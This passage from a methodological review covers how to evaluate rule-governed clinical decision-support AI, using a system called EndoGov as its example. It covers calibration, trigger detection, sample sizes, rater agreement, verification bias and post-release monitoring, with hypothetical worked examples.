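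*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tests both coverage and how often the system recommends a harmful action for severe cases. The second test is closer to what a guideline-governed system needs. For EndoGov, it could mean a separate limit on how often high-risk patients get a low-risk label. Dai and colleagues leave conformal methods for the soft path to future work.

### Safety classifiers and image generators

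Safety classifiers for chatbots, also called guard models, have similar problems with confidence. By Hu's account, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine of them on twelve benchmarks and found overconfidence. Hu's own study tested six general-purpose language models, and all were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and at 9.0 a stated confidence of 99.9% becomes 68%.

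The four dedicated guard models in the study had a lower average ECE than the general-purpose models (0.13 compared with 0.205, excluding tests that overlapped with the guards' training data). But good calibration can't make up for poor trigger exposure. Two of the guards, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful texts, respectively, in ShieldGemma's case in large part because its policy covers only four types of harm.

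Hu tested mostly small, older models, but *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also reports that good classifiers can be poorly calibrated. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among its best classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable than LLaDA-Guard's, which had the lowest average ECE (0.0875). The paper also reports the overconfident error rate, the share of all cases that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. This rate suits the hard path better than ECE because confident errors can't cancel out. EndoGov's nine hard-path errors give it an overconfident error rate of at least 1.7%.

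Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models*, studied how well a score predicts whether a generated image contains a sensitive concept, such as nudity or a real person's identity. They treated a similarity score as a probability, much as EndoGov's molecular module does with RNA. Measured against human labels, the raw scores had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.091 to 0.176 across six test settings. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases as the score rises, reduced the error to between 0.039 and 0.081.

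The correction also changed up to 17% of decisions at a fixed threshold. Hu's decisions stayed the same because a model choosing between two labels uses a threshold of 50%, and temperature scaling never moves a probability across 50%. It can move probabilities across other thresholds, such as 60% or 90%, and so change the decisions of a policy that uses them. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the changed decisions were better. They also fitted the correction on a mix of ordinary and disguised prompts, so it may not work for new kinds of prompt.

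### Calibration by path, source and subgroup

Testers of a guideline-governed system should report the stated confidence and the share of correct labels for each combination of path and detection source. In EndoGov's published totals, for example, all 22 soft-path errors came from RNA-based cases, so the other four RNA-based errors and all five errors in cases with direct results must have been on the hard path. Dai and colleagues don't report how many RNA-based cases took the hard path, so readers can't work out how often a stated confidence of 1.0 was justified for those cases.

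Within each path, testers should also separate results by detected subtype or, on the hard path, by the rule that fired. Each figure needs a count and an interval, since some groups will be very small. The system can then show the measured figure for that rule and source instead of 1.0. The label should stay mandatory even when confidence in the trigger is low. Low confidence is a reason to repeat the test or refer the patient, and averaging the rule with other evidence would bring back the problem the rule was meant to solve.

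These figures will go out of date. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, recommends checking calibration overall and in each subgroup every year, and whenever the model or the patient population changes. Such measures often have no accepted limit, so Kelly proposes comparing them with their values at deployment. If they have worsened materially, the hospital should recalibrate or retrain the model, investigate the cause or consider suspending the system. A new edition of the guideline should trigger the same check, even if the model and the patients haven't changed.

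## How to design a study that measures every layer

A team has to plan these measurements before it runs the system, because it can't recover some of the records afterwards. The preparation has three steps:

1. List the rules. For each one, write down every condition that makes up its trigger, the label it requires, its priority, its exceptions and the guideline edition it comes from.
2. Fix the reference standard. Experts who can't see the system's output establish which triggers each patient really has and which label the current guideline requires.
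3. Log every case. Record the facts that reached the governance layer, where each fact came from, every rule that matched, the rule that decided the case, and the label and confidence the system released.

EndoGov's audit record, as Dai and colleagues describe it, already covers much of this. A study also needs to record the version of the rule set and the doctor's final decision.

### Assigning each failure to one layer

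The team then takes every wrong label through the same checks and stops at the first one that fails:

1. Did the governance layer receive the correct facts? If not, the failure belongs to trigger exposure.
2. Given those facts, do the encoded rules require the same label as the current guideline? If not, it belongs to rule fidelity.
3. Does the released label match the encoded rules? If not, it belongs to enforcement.
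4. If no mandatory rule applies, the failure belongs to the soft path.

If the team stops at the first fault, it counts each wrong label only once, but it can miss a second fault in the same case. For example, if a system misses a p53 abnormality and its p53 rule is also wrong, the label will still be wrong after the detector is fixed. The team can find such cases by correcting the first fault in the log and rerunning the rules. It should also check the correct labels, since some will be right by coincidence.

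*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) recommends classifying failures by layer so that each reaches the people who can fix it. An invented legal citation, an answer from an outdated document index and a change in behaviour after a supplier's unannounced update can all look like model errors, but each needs a different fix.

### How many trigger cases are enough

To show with 95% confidence that the system detects more than 99% of triggers, the team needs 299 trigger cases without a miss. If the true sensitivity were only 99%, the chance of detecting n triggers in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. Finding 299 trigger cases would take about 30,000 unselected cases for a trigger that occurs in 1% of patients, or about 4,300 for POLEmut tumours, at 7%.

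Allowing one miss raises the requirement from 299 trigger cases to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. Good detectors will often need this allowance. One with a true sensitivity of 99.5% would miss none of 299 cases only 22% of the time, and one with 99.9% only 74%. The team should choose the sample size and the permitted number of misses in advance. If it keeps adding cases after each miss until the result looks acceptable, a poor detector has a better chance of passing.

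### Enriched samples and invented cases

Few hospitals can collect 30,000 cases for one rule, but they can use an enriched sample instead, for example 300 patients with the trigger from a laboratory archive and a random selection of patients without it. Sensitivity and specificity can be calculated directly from this sample. For any figure that combines the two groups, each patient must be weighted in proportion to the number of patients they represent in the full population.

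*TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters with an example. Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a heart condition, and 200 of them have it. The test finds 160 of the 200 and wrongly flags 100 of the other 800, so 62% of its positive results are correct. Now suppose only 1% of real patients have the condition. To represent a population of 10,000 patients, each of the 200 people with the condition counts as half a patient, and each of the 800 without it counts as about 12.4. The weighted counts are 80 correct positives and about 1,238 false ones, so only 6% of positive results are correct.

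Reweighting can't correct a biased choice of cases. Archives tend to hold clear diagnoses, which are easier to detect than doubtful ones. If the team finds its POLEmut patients by searching the same database field that the system reads, patients whose mutation is missing from that field will be left out of the study.

Invented cases can cover rules that real patients rarely trigger, such as the two EndoGov rules that never appeared in its log. Cases that each test one mechanism work well for this. If testers enter the cases as completed fields, they test only the governance layer. Testing detection requires raw evidence such as slides or RNA profiles. Results from invented cases belong in a separate table, because 1,000 easy cases could otherwise dilute a real violation rate to almost nothing.

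### Denominators fixed in advance

The study protocol should define the denominator of every rate and state how it handles borderline, incomplete and referred cases. In EndoGov's audit, for example, leaving out 12 borderline cases hid both known enforcement failures.

A better approach is to keep borderline cases and report a range. For EndoGov's end-to-end violation rate, the range would run from 3.1%, if the other ten borderline labels were right, to 7.6% (17 of 224), if all ten were wrong. Both figures are higher than the published 2.4%, but the range shows readers how much the rate depends on unsettled cases.

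The team should also keep trigger cases that the system refers to doctors in the denominator. If the system refers its 50 hardest trigger cases and the team drops them, the violation rate falls although the system handles no case better. The team should report how many labels complied with the rule, how many violated it, and how many patients the system referred.

### When the reference standard depends on judgement

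Experts have to decide whether a mutation counts as pathogenic, what a guideline footnote means, and sometimes which layer caused a failure. At least two experts should judge each question independently, and the study should report their agreement corrected for chance. Raw agreement is nearly useless for rare findings. If two reviewers each mark 20 of 1,000 cases as borderline and never choose the same case, they still agree on 96% of cases, but their Cohen's kappa is −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

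*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers related to the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 (47%) reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers to cover different kinds of mistake, so the 47% is not an estimate for the whole field. The count itself is reliable, since Caban and three language models independently recorded which statistic each paper used, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83. Alpha resembles kappa but can handle any number of raters, missing ratings and ordered scales. On the harder question of whether a paper had used its statistic properly, alpha was only 0.54.

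Caban proposes these minimum values of alpha:

| Purpose of the ratings | Minimum alpha |
|---|---|
| Exploratory tests of capability | 0.67 |
| Scoring safety, bias or risk | 0.70 |
| Decisions about deployment or regulatory compliance | 0.80 |

Krippendorff's older guidance also uses 0.67 as the threshold for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for reliable ones. The 0.70 is Caban's own proposal. A team that uses ratings to decide whether to release a medical system should aim for 0.80.

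Even specialists can disagree widely when they rate the same responses. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists rated a model's mental-health responses. The paper measures their reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is close to 1 when differences in the ratings come from the responses rather than the raters. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. It was lowest for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, which bear directly on safety, and alpha for that factor was −0.203. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised the factor's ICC only to 0.223. The paper attributes the disagreement to different clinical frameworks. If that is correct, hiring more raters would produce an average of their views without resolving the disagreement.

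*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reports better agreement in the same field. Four raters used a staged scale to judge how far models had recognised a user's delusions, and they reached an alpha of 0.76 and an ICC of 0.82. The task was different, so the scale may not explain all of the improvement, but the result fits Caban's advice that a team whose raters can't reach the threshold should define the question better instead of lowering the threshold. For EndoGov, that could mean replacing "POLE ultramutation confirmed" with a list of accepted mutations.

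Language models used as judges need the same check. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Self-evaluative reliability*, cite one study in which three models judged the reasoning in 1,000 hospital cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.087 to 0.223, and another on clinical summaries in which the ICC reached 0.818. Teams therefore can't assume a judge that works for one task will work for another.

A judge can also rank answers well but apply a pass mark wrongly. If it always scores one point above the experts, its ranking matches theirs but too many answers pass. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health* (2025), four model judges ranked responses for empathy and helpfulness much as human experts did (ICC 0.73 to 0.91), but agreed with them less on the scores themselves (0.29 to 0.74). Agreement on safety and relevance scores was only 0.12 to 0.28.

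Automatic checkers have no such disagreement to measure, because the same code always gives the same result, even when it is wrong. In Caban's example, a program that checks answers about the capital of France for the word "Paris" always accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is." EndoGov's validator has the same weakness because it shares its rules with the code it checks.

### An invented system with 10,000 cases

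In a hypothetical study, a hospital tests a system on 10,000 consecutive patients. Experts establish the true triggers for all of them and find that a mandatory rule applies to 600. The system detects the trigger in 582 of these patients and misses it in 18, ten of whom get the wrong label. Six of the 582 also get the wrong label because the code follows an encoded rule that omits an exception in the guideline. The system also reports 47 false triggers, which lead to 30 wrong labels. The remaining 9,353 patients take the soft path, where 468 labels are wrong.

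Overall accuracy is 94.9%, which gives no hint of where to start. The team had set a target for each layer in advance:

| Measure | Count | Rate (90% interval) | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger sensitivity | 582 of 600 | 97.0% (95.6–98.1%) | above 99% | fail: restrict release by detection source |
| False-trigger rate | 47 of 9,400 | 0.5% (0.4–0.6%) | below 1% | pass |
| Wrongly encoded rule | 6 of 582 | 1.0% (0.4–2.0%) | none | fail: add the missing exception |
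| Conditional violation rate, against the encoded rules | 0 of 582 | 0% (0–0.5%) | below 1% | pass |
| End-to-end violation rate | 16 of 600 | 2.7% (1.7–4.0%) | below 1% | fail: no general release |
| Soft-path error rate | 468 of 9,353 | 5.0% (4.6–5.4%) | below 6% | pass |
| Correct labels at 100% stated confidence | 593 of 629 | 94.3% (92.5–95.7%) | matches stated confidence | fail: show the measured figure |

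Each end of a 90% interval is a one-sided 95% limit, the same standard as in the 299-case calculation. A rate passes only if its whole interval meets the target. One confirmed mismatch is enough reason to correct a wrongly encoded rule, without a statistical test.

The protocol also required separate results for each detection source. Direct tests missed one of 500 triggers, which meets the 99% target, but inference from RNA missed 17 of 100. After adding the exception, the hospital could therefore release labels for patients with direct results and refer everyone else to a doctor. It should first confirm the corrected system on new patients, because these 10,000 helped reveal the fault.

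### What happens if reviewers open only flagged cases

Establishing the truth for all 10,000 patients is expensive, but reviewing only the 629 in whom the system reported a trigger would make the system look safer than it is. Reviewers would find 582 real triggers, 47 false ones and no misses. Sensitivity would appear to be 100%, and the end-to-end violation rate would appear to be 1.0% instead of 2.7%. Statisticians call this verification bias, because the system's own output determines which patients reviewers check.

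Adding a random sample of unflagged patients removes the bias, but the sample has to be large. The 18 missed triggers are spread among 9,371 unflagged patients, so a sample of 500 has about a 37% chance of including none of them. The team can improve its chances of finding them by reviewing every unflagged patient with a warning sign, such as a weak RNA match, along with a random tenth of the rest. Each miss in that tenth then counts as ten. Cases that doctors complain about can't replace the random sample, because nobody knows what share of the misses they represent.

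### Identical outputs, different repairs

Imagine two systems that release the same label and the same scores for every patient. Their AUC, accuracy, ECE and end-to-end violation rate must all be identical. Among 1,000 patients with a trigger, both break a rule 30 times, but their logs differ:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed triggers | 60 | 12 |
| Violations after a missed trigger | 30 | 6 |
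| Violations after a detected trigger | 0 | 24 |
| Violations if the team finds half of the missed triggers | about 15 | about 27 |
| Violations if the team corrects the rule code | 30 | 6 |

System A needs better detection, perhaps through more sequencing. Programmers could remove most of system B's violations by correcting its code, but correcting system A's code would achieve nothing. The hospital could not determine which repair to pay for using any measure calculated from the outputs alone.

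### Monitoring after release

After release, the hospital no longer has a reference standard for every patient, but it can still monitor a few signals available immediately from the log.

The trigger rate is the simplest measure to monitor. The invented system should report about 63 triggers per 1,000 patients. With the usual limits of three standard deviations, a month with 1,000 patients raises an alarm only if the count is below 40 or above 86. If the detector lost a quarter of its triggers, the expected monthly count would be 47, which is within those limits. Over three months, the expected count would be about 142, below the lower limit of 149. The hospital should therefore check longer periods as well as single months, and count each rule separately.

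A change in detection sources can give an earlier warning. As a rough estimate, EndoGov's overall accuracy would fall from about 94% to 89% if the share of patients with direct results fell from 67% to 30% and its accuracy for each source stayed the same (98.6% with direct results, 85.2% with RNA). Staff could see the change in sources on the day a laboratory feed failed.

Override rates are harder to interpret. More overrides of one rule may mean that the rule is outdated, that its trigger is often false, or that new staff don't know the guideline. Fewer overrides may mean that the labels have improved or that doctors have stopped checking them. The review *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends that researchers document how clinicians review, override or act on recommendations. If a hospital records the reason for each override,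 it can tell these explanations apart.

All these signals can stay normal during a failure. Bajaj classified 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning monitoring did not reveal them. The figure is only a rough guide, since public incidents aren't a random sample and one of the six failure classes is silent by definition. Bajaj also cites a study in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of a system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

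Hospitals therefore need to keep verifying a random sample of unflagged patients. In the invented system, checking 50 a month would find only about one miss a year, too few to detect a slight decline in sensitivity. But if sensitivity fell to 50%, the checks would find at least one miss in about four months out of five. If the hospital also relies on the system's own warnings, Dinc and Ardic recommend testing them against an independent reference, with thresholds set in advance, and repeating the test after relevant changes to the system.

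### What reporting guidelines ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models. Several items support the design described here. Authors should justify the sample size, give reasons for omitting data, say where readers can find the protocol, and show how patients moved through the study. They should also report any blinding of the people who assess outcomes, and give performance with confidence intervals, including for "key subgroups".

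The checklist has no item for trigger sensitivity, rule violations or the layer responsible for an error. A team could treat the patients covered by each rule as a key subgroup, but the checklist's example is sociodemographic groups, and a study could follow every item without reporting any missed triggers. Collins and colleagues intend the checklist as a minimum for reporting, not as instructions for evaluating a model.

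DECIDE-AI (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), published as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, applies to the first small-scale use of such systems with real patients. It has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. It comes closer to attributing failures because it covers errors from the system's recommendations, from software or hardware, and from users. But a missed trigger, a wrongly encoded rule and a soft-path mistake would all count as recommendation errors.

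Compliance is also poor. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, a scoping review, found six clinical evaluations, which reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items. None of the six reported whether any errors had occurred. Until the checklists change, teams can add two tables to the standard report, one with the four detection counts for each trigger and one that assigns every wrong label to a layer.
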